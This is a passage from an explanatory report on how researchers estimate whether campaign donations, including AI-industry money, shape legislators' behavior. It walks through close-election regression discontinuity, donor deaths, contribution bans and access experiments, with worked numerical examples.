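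The same problem affects *Cannabis industry campaign expenditures in Colorado, 2005–2021*. For every $10,000 that state legislators had received from the industry before the 2017–2018 session, their votes scored 0.457 points friendlier to it on a scale from −1 to 1. The donations came before the votes, but the industry could have given to legislators who were already friendly.

Floor speeches provide more dates to compare with donations than votes do. *Donor activity is associated with US legislators' attention to political issues* covers House speeches from 1995 to 2018 and includes a method for pairing speeches with donations made around the same time. A member's donors were a better predictor of which issues she talked about than her party, home state or committees. This is evidence about legislators' behavior, but it is only an association, and it concerns which issues they discuss rather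 than which side they take.

For AI, a researcher could count public endorsements of preemption before and after each member's first AI donation. Suppose 3 of 40 recipients endorse it in the eight weeks before their first gift and another 9 in the eight weeks after. Among 40 similar members who receive nothing, the numbers over the same weeks are 3 and 7. Endorsements rose by 6 among recipients and 4 among the others, a difference of 2 that might be due to the money.

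But the donor may have given because it knew those two endorsements were coming, and dates can't rule this out if the donor chose when to give. In a stronger test, something outside the donor's control would determine who gets money or when.

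## Close elections and close primaries

A very close election approximates such a test. Although donors choose which candidates to back, they can't determine who wins a race decided by a few hundred votes. Researchers take advantage of this with a design called regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, in this case a tied vote.

### How regression discontinuity works

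Suppose an AI donor backs one of the top two candidates in each of many primaries. Backed candidates who win by 40 points probably differ from those who lose by 40, and so do their districts. But those who win by half a point probably ran in much the same kind of race as those who lose by half a point, since rain in one town could have reversed either result. The seats where the backed candidate barely lost are therefore a good guide to what would have happened in the seats where the backed candidate barely won if that candidate had lost instead.

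Lee and colleagues assume only that some part of the final vote is unpredictable, so luck matters more as the margin shrinks. This can hold even when one candidate starts as the favorite.

The usual equation is:

outcome = a + b × win + c × margin + d × win × margin + error

"Win" is 1 if the backed candidate won and 0 otherwise, and "margin" is that candidate's lead in percentage points, which is negative after a loss. The equation fits one line to the losses and another to the wins, and the coefficient b is the gap between them at a margin of zero. Researchers call this a local regression because it uses only races near the cut-off.

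In this invented example, each row contains the same number of primaries, and the outcome is whether the seat's next holder votes for a bill the donor wants:

| Backed candidate's margin | Seats that vote for the bill |
|---|---|
| Lost by 5 to 10 points | 30% |
| Lost by 0 to 5 points | 36% |
| Won by 0 to 5 points | 54% |
| Won by 5 to 10 points | 60% |

Support is 57 percent across all wins and 33 percent across all losses, a gap of 24 points. In races within 5 points, the gap is 54 − 36 = 18 points. But among both wins and losses, support rises by 1.2 points for each point of the backed candidate's margin, perhaps because backed candidates do better in districts that already like the industry. Extending the trend line for each group to a tie gives 51 percent for wins and 39 percent for losses, so the estimated effect is 12 points.

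The bandwidth is the range of margins that a researcher includes. A narrow bandwidth leaves fewer races and more noise, while a wide one includes races that are less alike and that a straight line may fit badly. *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?* (Marshall, 2022) describes the common solution, which is to let a program choose the bandwidth that minimizes the expected squared error of the estimate. Reporting the results for half and double that bandwidth is still worthwhile.

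Even a statistically significant jump can be hard to believe. One published article reported that U.S. governors who narrowly won their elections lived 5 to 10 years longer than candidates who narrowly lost. The statistics blog post *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020) gives common sense as the first reason to reject the claim.

### Checks for sorting and balance

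The design fails if somebody can control which side of the cut-off a race lands on, which researchers call sorting. They check for it by counting how many races backed candidates narrowly win and how many they narrowly lose. The two counts should be about equal if nobody controls the margin precisely. A split of 30 narrow wins and 10 narrow losses would be good reason to worry, because chance produces a split that uneven only about twice in 1,000 tries.

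Real sorting could happen if well-funded candidates are better at winning recounts, but a researcher can also create the appearance of sorting by accident. Many PACs give to a nominee right after the primary, so counting donations from the whole cycle will label some winners as "backed" only because they won. The list of backed candidates should be based only on donations made before primary day.

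In recent decades, the incumbent's party has won a suspiciously large share of close general elections for the U.S. House. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in other American elections and in nine other countries but haven't found it. The House pattern may be a fluke, but a study of House races should check for it.

The other main check is for balance. Districts on the two sides of the cut-off should be alike in everything settled before the election. Snyder, Folke and Hirano (2015), in *Partisan Imbalance in Regression Discontinuity Studies Based on Electoral Thresholds*, explain that an imbalance may mean something unobserved affects both who wins and the outcome being studied. Lee and colleagues found that districts Democrats barely won were similar to districts they barely lost in income, education and most other traits. The districts' earlier voting scores differed by only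 3.5 points out of 100, with a standard error of 5.6. For AI policy, the most useful balance check would be to compare how each seat's legislator voted on technology before the primary.

Sorting can also be what a researcher is looking for, as with the surplus of narrow House wins that Matter and colleagues found. Suppose 60 bills pass by a handful of votes and 30 fail by a handful. The split might have been 45 to 45 before donors turned 15 narrow defeats into narrow wins. Or 60 bills might have been heading for narrow defeat before House leaders pulled 30 of them from the schedule. Both explanations produce the same count, so a researcher would need a list of the bills that leaders postponed to distinguish them. The surplus also means that bills that barely pass are a poor match for bills that barely fail, so comparing them is not a good natural experiment.

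### What a close primary can tell you about donors

In the primary example, the backed candidates received the donor's money whether they won or lost, so the two sides of the cut-off differ only in who won. The 12-point jump is the effect of nominating the backed candidate instead of the rival. This is a replacement effect, and it could be just as large if the money had not changed any backed candidate's views.

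The jump also doesn't show that the money won the primary. For that, the researcher needs a separate estimate of how much the money improved the candidate's chances:

effect of the money through replacement = change in the chance of winning × effect of winning

If the donor's ads raise a candidate's chance of winning the nomination from 40 to 50 percent, and nominating that candidate makes whoever wins the seat 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, the money raises the chance that the seat's legislator supports the bill by 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 points.

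Close primaries with an incumbent can understate a donor's influence. Suppose a donor funds a challenger and the incumbent survives by 300 votes. The incumbent may then move toward the donor's position to avoid a repeat. Seats the challengers lost would then look more like seats they won, and the jump would shrink even though the donor had influenced both groups. Primaries for open seats avoid this problem because no incumbent is running.

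### Electing positions or affecting them

Lee and colleagues separated changes in who held a seat from changes in how representatives behaved. They used 915 House elections from 1946 to 1995 in which the Democrat received between 48 and 52 percent of the vote, and followed each seat through the next election.

A narrow Democratic win has two possible effects on how the seat votes after the next election. It makes the next winner more likely to be a Democrat, because the party that holds a seat has an advantage. It might also change the positions that candidates take, because a Democrat defending a seat is in a stronger position than one challenging a Republican and may feel less need to compromise. So:

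total effect = (party gap × change in the chance of holding the seat) + change in candidates' positions

The first part is the "elect" component and the second is the "affect" component. Lee and colleagues measured positions with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that rates members from 0 to 100 on about 20 votes per Congress.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Total effect of a narrow Democratic win on the seat's score after the next election | 21.2 points |
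| Gap between narrowly elected Democrats and Republicans in the current term | 47.6 points |
| Increase in the chance that a Democrat wins the next election | 0.48 |
| Elect component (47.6 × 0.48) | 22.8 points |
| Affect component (21.2 − 22.8) | −1.6 points |

The affect component is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Narrow winners voted very differently depending on their party, but the strength of their electoral position did not noticeably change how they voted. The result also held with other voting scores.

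Lee and colleagues count campaign resources as one source of electoral strength. If money only makes a candidate more likely to win, their result suggests it won't change the candidate's general voting record. But a donor may also expect something in return, which the study doesn't test. A score based on 20 votes could easily miss a concession on one bill.

Using the formula for donors would require close races between a backed and an unbacked candidate, and the winners' scores on the donor's issue after both that election and the next. Suppose backed winners score 40 points higher than unbacked winners, and a backed candidate's narrow win raises the chance that a backed candidate holds the seat next term by 0.5. The elect component is then 0.5 × 40, or 20 points. If next-term scores are 26 points higher in seats that backed candidates narrowly won than in seats they narrowly lost, the other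 6 points come from candidates taking different positions than they otherwise would have, perhaps because rivals saw the donor's side win and copied its position.

This calculation depends on the donor choosing candidates consistently. If the donor switches its support to whoever won the last race, "backed" no longer describes the same kind of candidate in both elections. And the 6 points would measure how candidates respond to an election result, which is different from how a legislator responds to a donation.

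### When extremists narrowly win primaries

A donor's preferred candidate can win the primary and still lose the general election. Hall (2015) studied this risk for ideologically extreme candidates in U.S. House primaries from 1980 to 2010. Hall estimated each candidate's ideology from the other politicians their primary donors had supported, and kept only the primaries in which the top two candidates were far apart by this measure.

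When the more extreme candidate narrowly won the primary, the party's share of the general-election vote fell by about 8 to 12 percentage points, and its chance of winning the seat fell by 35 to 53 points. As a result, nominating a more extreme Democrat made the seat's later voting record more conservative on average, and nominating a more extreme Republican made it more liberal. This effect was still visible eight years later.

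Hall found that nominating an extremist moved the seat toward the other party, except in districts that were safe for the extremist's party. For Republican primaries in districts that weren't safe, one of his models estimates a shift of 0.31 points to the left on the NOMINATE scale, which runs from about −1 to 1. In safe districts, it estimates a shift of 0.13 points to the right.

A candidate backed by an AI donor isn't necessarily an extremist, so the size of the penalty doesn't carry over. But the study does show that the outcome to measure is the votes cast by whoever wins the seat in the general election. A researcher who drops the seats that the backed nominee lost in November will miss the cases where the donor's success in the primary backfired, and will also bias the comparison, because the remaining nominees are no longer a random selection of narrow primary winners.

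### Why the design can't isolate donor backing

Hall's estimates compare candidates who may differ in much more than ideology. Marshall argues that this problem is worse than most researchers realize. Researchers know that donors choose candidates who already agree with them, but Marshall shows that studying close races would create further differences between candidates even if donors picked them at random.

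Suppose a donor's ads are worth 10 points in a primary. If the race still ends in a tie, something must have made up those 10 points for the other candidate. It may have been luck, but it may also have been experience, charm or a more popular position. Marshall calls these offsetting qualities compensating differentials. If you measure them by the points of margin they are worth, a simple version of Marshall's formula is:

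expected shortfall in other qualities = advantage from backing × variance of qualities ÷ (variance of qualities + variance of luck)

If both variances are 100, the backed candidate in a tied race is on average 10 × 100 ÷ 200 = 5 points weaker in other qualities and loses the other 5 points to bad luck.

Now suppose the quality that helps unbacked candidates catch up is a promise to regulate AI companies strictly, and each point of margin it earns makes the winner 2 percentage points less likely to support the industry's bill. Unbacked winners will then be 10 percentage points less likely to support the bill than backed winners, even if the donor's support doesn't change how anyone votes in office. If luck matters much more, with a variance of 900, the shortfall is only 1 point and the false effect is only 2 percentage points.

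The false effect also disappears if backing doesn't win votes, or if the offsetting qualities are unrelated to the outcome. Neither is plausible for a super PAC, which buys ads to win votes. Marshall reviewed 126 published studies that compare types of narrow winners and found that 118 didn't mention the problem. The problem may remain even if backed and unbacked winners look alike on every recorded trait, because whatever offset the advantage may be missing from the data.

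One reply is that people often want to know the combined effect of all the differences between the candidates. In a 2024 summary of the article, Marshall accepts that close elections can measure the effect of electing one kind of candidate over another, and that this is useful when it matches a real choice, such as which candidates a party should recruit. The combined effect is also the right quantity for studying replacement, where the question is how the seat's holder would have voted had the other candidate won.

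Defenders of the design also argue that the effect of a single trait is often meaningless, because nobody can change a politician's sex or party and leave everything else the same. This argument is less convincing for donations, because a donor can decide not to give. It therefore makes sense to ask what the same candidate would have done without the money, but a close primary doesn't answer that question.

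The primary result can also change who gives money later, which adds another difference between the nominees being compared. Hall found that extreme nominees received a much smaller share of their non-individual contributions from PACs. Meisels studied close House primaries from 1980 to 2020 and found that extreme nominees raised about as much as moderate ones from corporate PACs and from individuals. Both findings can be true because Hall measured a share and Meisels measured totals. Still, anyone studying a nominee's later votes should record the money that arrived after the primary.

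Close races are also unusual in other ways. *Betting on the right horse*, a study of House elections from 1974 to 2024, uses incumbents' deaths as chance changes in how competitive districts are, and finds that corporate contributions rise afterward. A sample of close races also leaves out any contest that a donor's money turned into a landslide, even though the money may have mattered most there.

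### Comparing donors instead of legislators

Some researchers reverse the design and compare companies that backed narrow winners with companies that backed narrow losers. All the companies chose to give, but whether their candidate won was a matter of luck.

Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, applied this method to 13 special elections for Congress between 1998 and 2010, each decided by 5 points or less. Special elections fill seats that open unexpectedly, and they usually happen one at a time, so it is easier to link a change in a stock price to a particular result. Akey measured each company's abnormal return, which is the part of its stock's movement that the wider market doesn't explain.

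The data covered 97 companies and 258 contributions. In the week or so around the election, the stocks of companies that had backed the winner outperformed those of companies that had backed the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 percent, depending on the model. Most of the gap came from stock losses among the losers' donors. The published version (Akey 2015) reports a difference of 3 percent.

These returns are enormous for contributions that the law capped at $10,000 per election cycle. Akey doesn't think the contributions alone could be worth that much, and treats them as a sign of a wider relationship. For example, John Thune spent two years as a lobbyist for a railroad company before narrowly winning a Senate seat in 2004. In his first year, he added a provision to a transport bill that let the company apply for nearly $2.5 billion in federal funding, although the application was later denied. The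 company had donated to his campaign, but the donation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since he had also worked for the company.

Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) used the same idea on a much larger scale and found almost no effect. Their summary for the Cato Institute describes data from nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies. According to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), a narrow win by a company's candidate raised the company's stock price by an average of 0.05 percent, which was not statistically significant. The researchers could rule out an average effect above 0.3 percent.

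They also studied 119 Senate races in which a betting market tracked the candidates' chances. When a candidate's odds improved, the stocks of the companies that had donated to that candidate didn't noticeably rise.

Akey's lowest estimate is more than five times the highest effect that Fowler and colleagues consider plausible, so both can't be right about the typical donor. The most important difference is probably the number of elections. Akey has 258 contributions but only 13 chance events, because all the companies that backed the same candidate won or lost together. If the winners' donors happened to do well that week for unrelated reasons in a few of those elections, the estimate would rise. Akey ran two checks that help, though neither adds more elections. Leaving out the most influential elections didn't change the result, and there was no similar gap in special elections that weren't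 close.

Fowler and colleagues also found no effect when they looked only at Senate races or only at races for governor. Their full sample includes races for state legislatures, where the effect might be smaller because one state legislator can't do much for a national company. General elections decide hundreds of races on the same day, which makes stock prices harder to interpret, but the large sample still produced a fairly precise estimate.

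A better explanation may be that a few companies have much more at stake than the rest. *Policy Uncertainty, Political Capital, and Firm Risk-Taking* (Akey and Lewellen, 2017) found that gaining or losing a political connection matters more to companies that are especially sensitive to policy. An average over 3,000 companies could hide a large effect on a few of them, and AI developers facing their first major federal rules could easily be in that group. For the typical corporate donor, though, the larger study is much stronger evidence.

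Even a tiny percentage of a company's value can be a lot of money. The median company in the larger study was worth about $1 billion, so 0.05 percent of its value is $500,000 and 0.3 percent is $3 million. It gave only $3,750 per election cycle. The study therefore makes huge favors unlikely, but a small favor could still be worth far more than the donations.

Stock prices measure what investors expect, and investors may be wrong about what legislators will do. Two other studies measure more direct outcomes. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* compares companies that supported more winners in close congressional races with companies that supported fewer. Those with more winners faced as many investigations under the Clean Air Act and polluted about as much, but they received fewer and smaller penalties. In a preliminary paper, *Returns to Political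 Contribution in Housing Markets*, Yu (2020) found that builders who had donated to narrowly elected mayors, typically around $1,000, later sold 5 to 12 percent more new housing than those who had backed the runner-up.

These results are harder to dismiss, but they still don't separate the effect of the donation from the effect of the politician's own views. A polluter presumably supports candidates who dislike strict enforcement, and such a candidate might go easy on every polluter after winning. One could check this by comparing donors with similar companies in the same state that gave nothing. If those companies benefit just as much when the candidate wins, the donation probably didn't cause the lenient treatment.

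### How many close primaries would be enough?

For AI policy, the biggest obstacle is the number of races. Suppose AI donors' preferred candidates narrowly win 10 primaries and narrowly lose 10, and about half of all the seats would support the donors' bill anyway. The standard error of a simple comparison is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10) = 0.224, or about 22 points

The minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 times that, or 63 points. Even if nominating the backed candidate raised a seat's chance of supporting the bill from 20 to 80 percent, the effect would be slightly too small to detect reliably.

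Fitting a line on each side of the cutoff makes the estimate even less precise, because it then depends on where each line meets the cutoff rather than on the average of all the races. If the margins are evenly spread, the standard error doubles and the minimum detectable effect is about 125 points, which exceeds the largest possible effect of 100.

Much larger studies also have this problem. Hall's analysis of who wins the general election, rerun on the 252 primaries with a large ideological gap, gives an effect of about 45 points with a standard error of about 18. That study would reliably detect only effects of about 50 points or more. When a study is this imprecise, the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too large, because smaller ones don't pass the test.

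Adding state legislative primaries would make the estimate more precise, as long as the candidates would vote on similar AI bills. Predicting each seat's vote from its party, district and earlier record would also help. If the prediction explained three-quarters of the variation in votes, it would halve the standard error and reduce the 63 points to about 31.

Without such a prediction, detecting a 20-point effect with the simple comparison would require about 98 narrow wins and 98 narrow losses. At 20 close primaries per election cycle, collecting that many would take about 20 years.

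## Donor deaths, contribution bans and experiments

A close election changes who holds the seat, so studying close elections mostly measures the effect of replacing legislators. To measure persuasion, a researcher needs the same legislator's donations to change for reasons unrelated to how the legislator was going to vote. Donor deaths and bans on certain gifts can provide such changes. Researchers can also run experiments that randomize what an office learns about its visitors.

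### When a top donor dies

Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2024), in *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence*, listed the 1,000 largest donors in each election cycle from 2004 to 2018 and searched for the ones who had died. They found 278 deaths, which cost 887 House candidates at least one donor. Their equation, in a version revised in April 2026, compares each candidate with herself across elections:

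win(i, t) = candidate(i) + cycle(t) + b × donor deaths(i, t) + controls + error(i, t)

The estimate of b is about −0.028, so each death lowers a candidate's chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5 points. The drop was 9.5 points in the tightest tenth of races and a statistically insignificant 1.3 points in the rest.

The design assumes that a donor's death doesn't coincide with anything else that changes the candidate's prospects. Battaglini and colleagues tested this in several ways. Candidates who were about to lose a donor had won about the same share of the vote as those who weren't, and their chances of winning had not been falling. Deaths among the oldest third of donors had about the same effect as deaths among younger ones, which suggests that candidates had not prepared for the deaths. The death of a top donor who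 lived in the candidate's state but had never given to her had no significant effect.

However, the number of donors a candidate has is not random, even though chance decides which of them die. About 1.4 percent of the listed donors died in a typical cycle, so a candidate with 40 donors could expect to lose one every other cycle, while a candidate with 4 could expect to lose one every 18 cycles. Candidates also collect donors over time, so deaths are more common late in a career, when a candidate may be losing support for other reasons. The estimate hardly changed when Battaglini and colleagues allowed for a separate trend for each candidate, which is reassuring. Controlling for the number and ages of each candidate's donors would be a more direct solution.

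The study estimates the effect of taking a donor out of politics altogether, rather than of removing one check. In the cycle of the death, the donor's own gifts to the candidate fell by only about $380 on average, and candidates who had received more from the donor didn't suffer more. But interest groups spent about $8,700 less on ads for the candidate, and other top donors gave less too. Battaglini and colleagues suggest that a prominent donor's check matters mainly because it signals to others that the candidate is worth supporting.

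The fall in the chance of winning is a replacement effect, and on average it is small. Narrowly elected Democrats and Republicans differed by about 48 points on the 100-point liberal voting score used by Lee and colleagues. If that gap still holds, a 2.8-percentage-point change in the chance of winning shifts the seat's expected score by 0.028 × 48, or about 1.3 points.

### What surviving legislators did differently

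Battaglini and colleagues looked for persuasion by following members who won election after a donor died during the campaign. In the next Congress, these members voted slightly closer to the middle of their own party. The shift was about 12 percent of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much legislators differ.

They also sponsored bills on a slightly narrower range of topics. The study measures this with Shannon entropy:

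topic spread = −Σ p(k) × log₂ p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of a legislator's bills that concern topic k. A legislator with 20 bills spread evenly over four topics scores 2. If she moves two of them, so that the split is 6, 6, 4 and 4, her score falls by 0.029. The estimated effect of a donor's death is a fall of 0.035, only slightly more than the effect of moving two bills out of 20.

Battaglini and colleagues think that donors add their own concerns to a legislator's agenda, and that the legislator returns to the party's priorities after the donor dies, which would be evidence of persuasion. But a member who has lost a powerful backer may also vote with the party because they need more help from it. Controlling for large gifts from the party didn't change the result, although parties can help their members in other ways. The study also can't show whether members moved away from what the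 donor wanted, because it lacks data on most donors' positions on the votes.

### How much would have happened anyway?

The study's result on bill sponsorship sounds much more dramatic. While the donor was alive, about half of the legislators sponsored a bill on a topic related to the donor's company. After the donor died, roughly 75 percent of these legislators sponsored no such bill in the next Congress.

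The figure does not show that three-quarters of them had been working for the donor. The topics are broad, such as health or defense, so a bill on rural hospitals could count as related to a drug company. More importantly, the figure covers only legislators whose donor died, and legislators often drop topics anyway. If every legislator had a 50 percent chance of sponsoring a bill on a given topic in any Congress, half of those who sponsored one would not do so in the next Congress, whether or not a donor had died. That would account for 50 of the 75 percentage points. The actual share who drop a topic without a donor's death could be lower, because some legislators have lasting interests, or higher, because others change committees.

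**Difference-in-differences**, which Kim and colleagues used in their study of lobbying, solves this problem by subtracting the change in a group that the event did not affect. In this invented example, the cells contain the share of legislators who sponsored a bill on the donor's topic:

| | First Congress | Next Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Donor died in between | 50% | 30% |
| Donor lived | 48% | 40% |

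effect = (30 − 50) − (40 − 48) = −12 percentage points

Sponsorship fell by 20 percentage points among legislators who lost a donor and by 8 points among the others. If it would have fallen by 8 points in the first group without the death, the death accounts for the remaining 12. The table includes legislators who sponsored nothing on the topic in the first Congress. Without them, every share in the first column would be 100 percent and could not rise.

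The two groups can start at different levels, but they must be on **parallel trends**, meaning that without the deaths, both would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier periods. The check can miss a problem if the earlier data are noisy, or if something else affects one group at the same time as the deaths. With many legislators and periods, a regression with legislator and year terms does the same subtraction.

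Battaglini and colleagues could probably fill in a table like this from their existing data. Their estimate for topic spread, which does use a comparison group, is small, which suggests that legislators would have dropped many of these topics anyway. But this is weak evidence, because a legislator who swaps one topic for another keeps the same spread.

### Changing what companies may give

A change in the law can affect donations to hundreds of politicians at once, as well as what donors could give in the future. A company that can no longer donate can't promise a gift or threaten to fund an opponent, so a ban can reveal influence that never appeared in the filings. But the resulting estimate combines the effects of persuading legislators, replacing them and threatening them.

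The design assumes that policy in the places that changed their rules would otherwise have followed the same trend as policy elsewhere. This may be false if, for example, a scandal leads a state both to ban corporate donations and to regulate companies more strictly. Comparing policy trends before the ban can reveal some of these cases.

Fouirnaies and Fowler (2021), in *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?*, studied insurers, which are among the biggest participants in state politics. They compared measures of the industry's performance within each state as the state's campaign finance rules changed. Across a range of outcomes and reforms, they found little evidence that being allowed to donate helped insurers, though some results suggested a benefit in states that elect their insurance commissioner.

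Van Orden's *Power Play* (2023) reached a very different conclusion about electric utilities. A 1935 federal law barred them from giving company funds to political campaigns. When Congress repealed it in 2005, these donations became legal in 30 states but stayed illegal in the other 20, which had their own bans. The repeal is a better natural experiment than most because the state politicians who stood to receive the money didn't choose when the rule changed.

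State regulators decide how much profit a utility may earn on its shareholders' investment. After accounting for earlier differences, Van Orden found that regulators set this return 0.4 percentage points higher in the 30 states than in the 20 after the repeal. That is worth roughly $4 million a year to each utility. Utilities' donations rose by about $46,000 a year, so each extra dollar of donations was associated with about $87 of permitted profit.

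The repeal also set off a wave of mergers, which would bias the estimate if mergers affected profits differently in the two groups of states. To check for this, Van Orden compared utilities that had the same parent company but operated in different groups of states, and the effect remained. The effect was also larger in states that allowed unlimited corporate donations than in states that capped them, which is easier to explain by donations than by mergers.

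Both studies could be right about their own industries. Utility regulators have a lot of discretion over the specific number they set for each company, while an insurer's performance also depends on things like competition and the size of claims, which could easily make the effect of a small favor hard to detect. The outcomes in both studies depend on regulators and markets as well as legislators, so neither study directly measures whether donations change votes.

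Difference-in-differences is less convincing when donors decide where the money changes. In *Funding the Growth Machine*, Gaudette and de Benedictis-Kessner (2025) used data on more than 3 million donations to candidates in city elections and found that more money from real estate developers led to more permits for multi-family housing. But developers may have given more in cities where they already expected a building boom. The effect was largest in races without an incumbent, and most of the money went to candidates who didn't hold the seat, so the effect, if it is real, probably comes from replacement, meaning that the money changed who held office.

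### Money that moves into lobbying

A ban may also have no visible effect because companies find other ways to spend the money. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018), in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, studied companies in the S&P 500 whose PACs gave candidates the legal maximum, then $10,000 per election cycle. They estimated that hitting this limit led a company to spend between $549,000 and $1.6 million more on lobbying per cycle. Chief executives also gave more of their own money when their company's PAC reached the limit.

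Part of the evidence comes from a regression discontinuity at the contribution limit. It assumes that without the limit, lobbying would not jump between companies whose PACs give $9,900 and those whose PACs give $10,000. Fremeth and colleagues checked that spending on advertising, research and dividends didn't jump at the limit.

But a PAC can choose which side of this cut-off it lands on, unlike a candidate in a very close election. A company that gives the maximum probably cares more about politics and would lobby more anyway. The estimate is 55 to 160 times the limit, which makes this explanation more likely. A company that wanted to give a candidate another few thousand dollars has no obvious reason to spend half a million on lobbyists instead. The limit also stayed the same throughout the study, so there was no way to compare lobbying before and after a change.

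The study is therefore only weak evidence that contribution limits push money into lobbying. But the possibility is serious enough that anyone studying a ban should also check whether lobbying and executives' personal donations rise when the ban takes effect.

### France's ban on corporate donations

In 1995, France unexpectedly banned companies from donating to political campaigns. Cagé, Le Pennec and Mougin used the ban to study what candidates tell voters in *Firm Donations and Political Rhetoric* (2024). Each candidate for the French parliament can write a two-page manifesto, which the state mails to voters a few days before the election. About a third of the candidates in 1993 had received corporate money. Cagé and colleagues compared the change in these candidates' manifestos between 1993 and 1997 with the change in other candidates' manifestos, allowing each party its own trend.

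According to the summary of *How Bans on Corporate Political Donations Influence Campaign Platforms* (2026), candidates who lost corporate money wrote less about their local area and more about national politics. A loss of one standard deviation in corporate donations reduced the local focus by 13 percent of a standard deviation. Candidates also wrote less about local economic issues, such as construction and retail, and more about social issues and foreign policy. Those from smaller parties used more extreme language.

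Candidates with less money didn't write shorter manifestos or cover a narrower range of policies, so the cost of writing for local voters probably doesn't explain the change. Cagé and colleagues think it is more likely that candidates changed their message to appeal to their party and to committed supporters, who were now their main sources of money. This would be persuasion, although it mainly affected which topics candidates emphasized.

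The evidence for parallel trends is limited. An earlier version, *Corporate Donations and Political Rhetoric* (2021), describes testing for them as challenging because of the timing of the reforms and the lack of data. It offers only suggestive evidence that candidates who received more corporate money in 1993 were not already following a different trend.

In the same version, the ban had no significant effect on the questions that winning candidates put to the government or on what they said in debates. Manifestos changed most among candidates with almost no chance of winning, so the study is much stronger evidence of an effect on campaign messages than of an effect on legislators.

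### Can researchers use the 2026 Supreme Court ruling?

The Supreme Court's ruling in NRSC v. FEC struck down the caps on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. It applied to the whole country on the same day, so there is no unaffected group of states to compare against.

The old caps were tighter in some races than in others. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, a national party could spend between $130,600 and $4,071,800 in coordination with a Senate candidate in 2026, depending on the state, and between $65,300 and $130,600 with a House candidate. A researcher could compare races where parties used to spend up to the cap with races where they stayed well below it. If the caps mattered, the ruling should have had a larger effect on the races where parties spent up to the cap.

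This would test the effect of party money, though, not of donations from an industry. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) explains that the limits on corporate PACs and on individuals' gifts to candidates and parties did not change. The FEC notes that parties could already spend unlimited amounts independently on a race. In *NRSC v. FEC*, Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) expect that donors may now find parties more appealing, but that could happen in every state at once.

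The timing is also bad because the ruling came four months before the midterms, when AI super PACs were already spending heavily. Parties mostly hit their caps in competitive races, and AI donors may have been drawn to those races because they were competitive. The candidates who first won seats in November have not yet cast any votes in Congress. From 2027, the ruling may help researchers test whether party money makes legislators more loyal to their party, but they are unlikely to learn much from it about AI donors.

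### Experiments on access

A researcher running an experiment doesn't have to wait for a donor to die or a new law to pass. Giving legislators money at random would raise legal and practical problems, so Kalla and Broockman randomized what congressional offices knew about the people requesting meetings.

Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed House offices to request meetings for about a dozen of its members in each district, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman first sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records, districts and seniority. They then randomly selected one office in each group to receive an email that called the visitors donors. The other two offices received the same email, except that it called the visitors constituents.

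People described to congressional offices as donors were more likely than those described as constituents to be offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff. When meetings with other senior staff are included, the rates were 18.8 percent for donors and 5.5 percent for constituents. But donors were no more likely to get a meeting of any kind. About 52 percent did, compared with 57 percent of constituents.

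To check whether chance could explain the gap, Kalla and Broockman assumed that the wording made no difference and repeated the random assignment many times on a computer. Fewer than 1 percent of these trials produced a gap as large as the real one. The researchers also had the group's staff use prepared replies to keep them from treating the two sets of offices differently.

The experiment measures access, including access granted in the hope of future donations. The emails described the visitors as donors but didn't say they had given to that particular legislator. Some offices may instead have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

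Donors may not get special treatment everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran an experiment with public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). This may be because officials are legally required to answer records requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom to meet.

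### When legislators lose their committee seats

If companies donate for access, they should give less to a legislator who loses power. *Money in Exile* (Powell and Grimmer, 2016) tested this with members who were forced off a committee. This happens when a party loses many seats in an election and its losses are uneven across committees, so some reelected members have to give up their places (Powell, 2014, an earlier version of the paper).

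Industries that the committee oversees gave less to the members who left and more to the new members from the other party. Since the departing members didn't choose to leave, a change in their interests can't easily explain the shift in donations. The design assumes that these members were not already losing donors, which a researcher can check by comparing the donations they received earlier with those received by similar members who stayed.

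These results show that businesses will pay for access to influential legislators. They can't establish whether losing the money changes how a member votes, because she loses her committee work and much of the lobbyists' attention at the same time.

### Votes that few people notice

Another approach uses changes in public attention rather than changes in donations. Balles, Matter and Stutzer found that House members were more likely to side with donors over their constituents in votes held while disasters filled the news than in votes held at quieter times.

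This design assumes that the disaster affects the vote only by distracting voters. House leaders could violate the assumption by waiting for a busy news week to schedule an unpopular bill. Researchers can check whether leaders had announced the vote before the disaster and whether the bills are similar to those from other weeks. A disaster in a member's own district can also affect her vote directly, so distant disasters are better.

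The approach is meant to detect persuasion, but selection can produce the same result. A member who privately agrees with her donors may vote with her constituents when they are paying attention and follow her own views when they aren't. The random timing of the disaster doesn't rule this out, because donors still choose which members to fund.

### Why money can buy access without changing policy

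It may seem that Fouirnaies and Fowler's result conflicts with Kalla and Broockman's. If donors get better meetings, why wouldn't they get better policies?

One reason is that few meetings change anyone's mind. Suppose being a donor raises the chance of a senior meeting by 10 percentage points, and 5 percent of these meetings win a vote that the donor would not otherwise have had. The effect on votes is:

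0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or half a percentage point

If about half of legislators would support the donor anyway, a study would need roughly 157,000 legislators in each group to reliably detect the effect of donations on votes. An experiment with 191 offices can detect the effect on meetings but has almost no chance of detecting the effect on votes.

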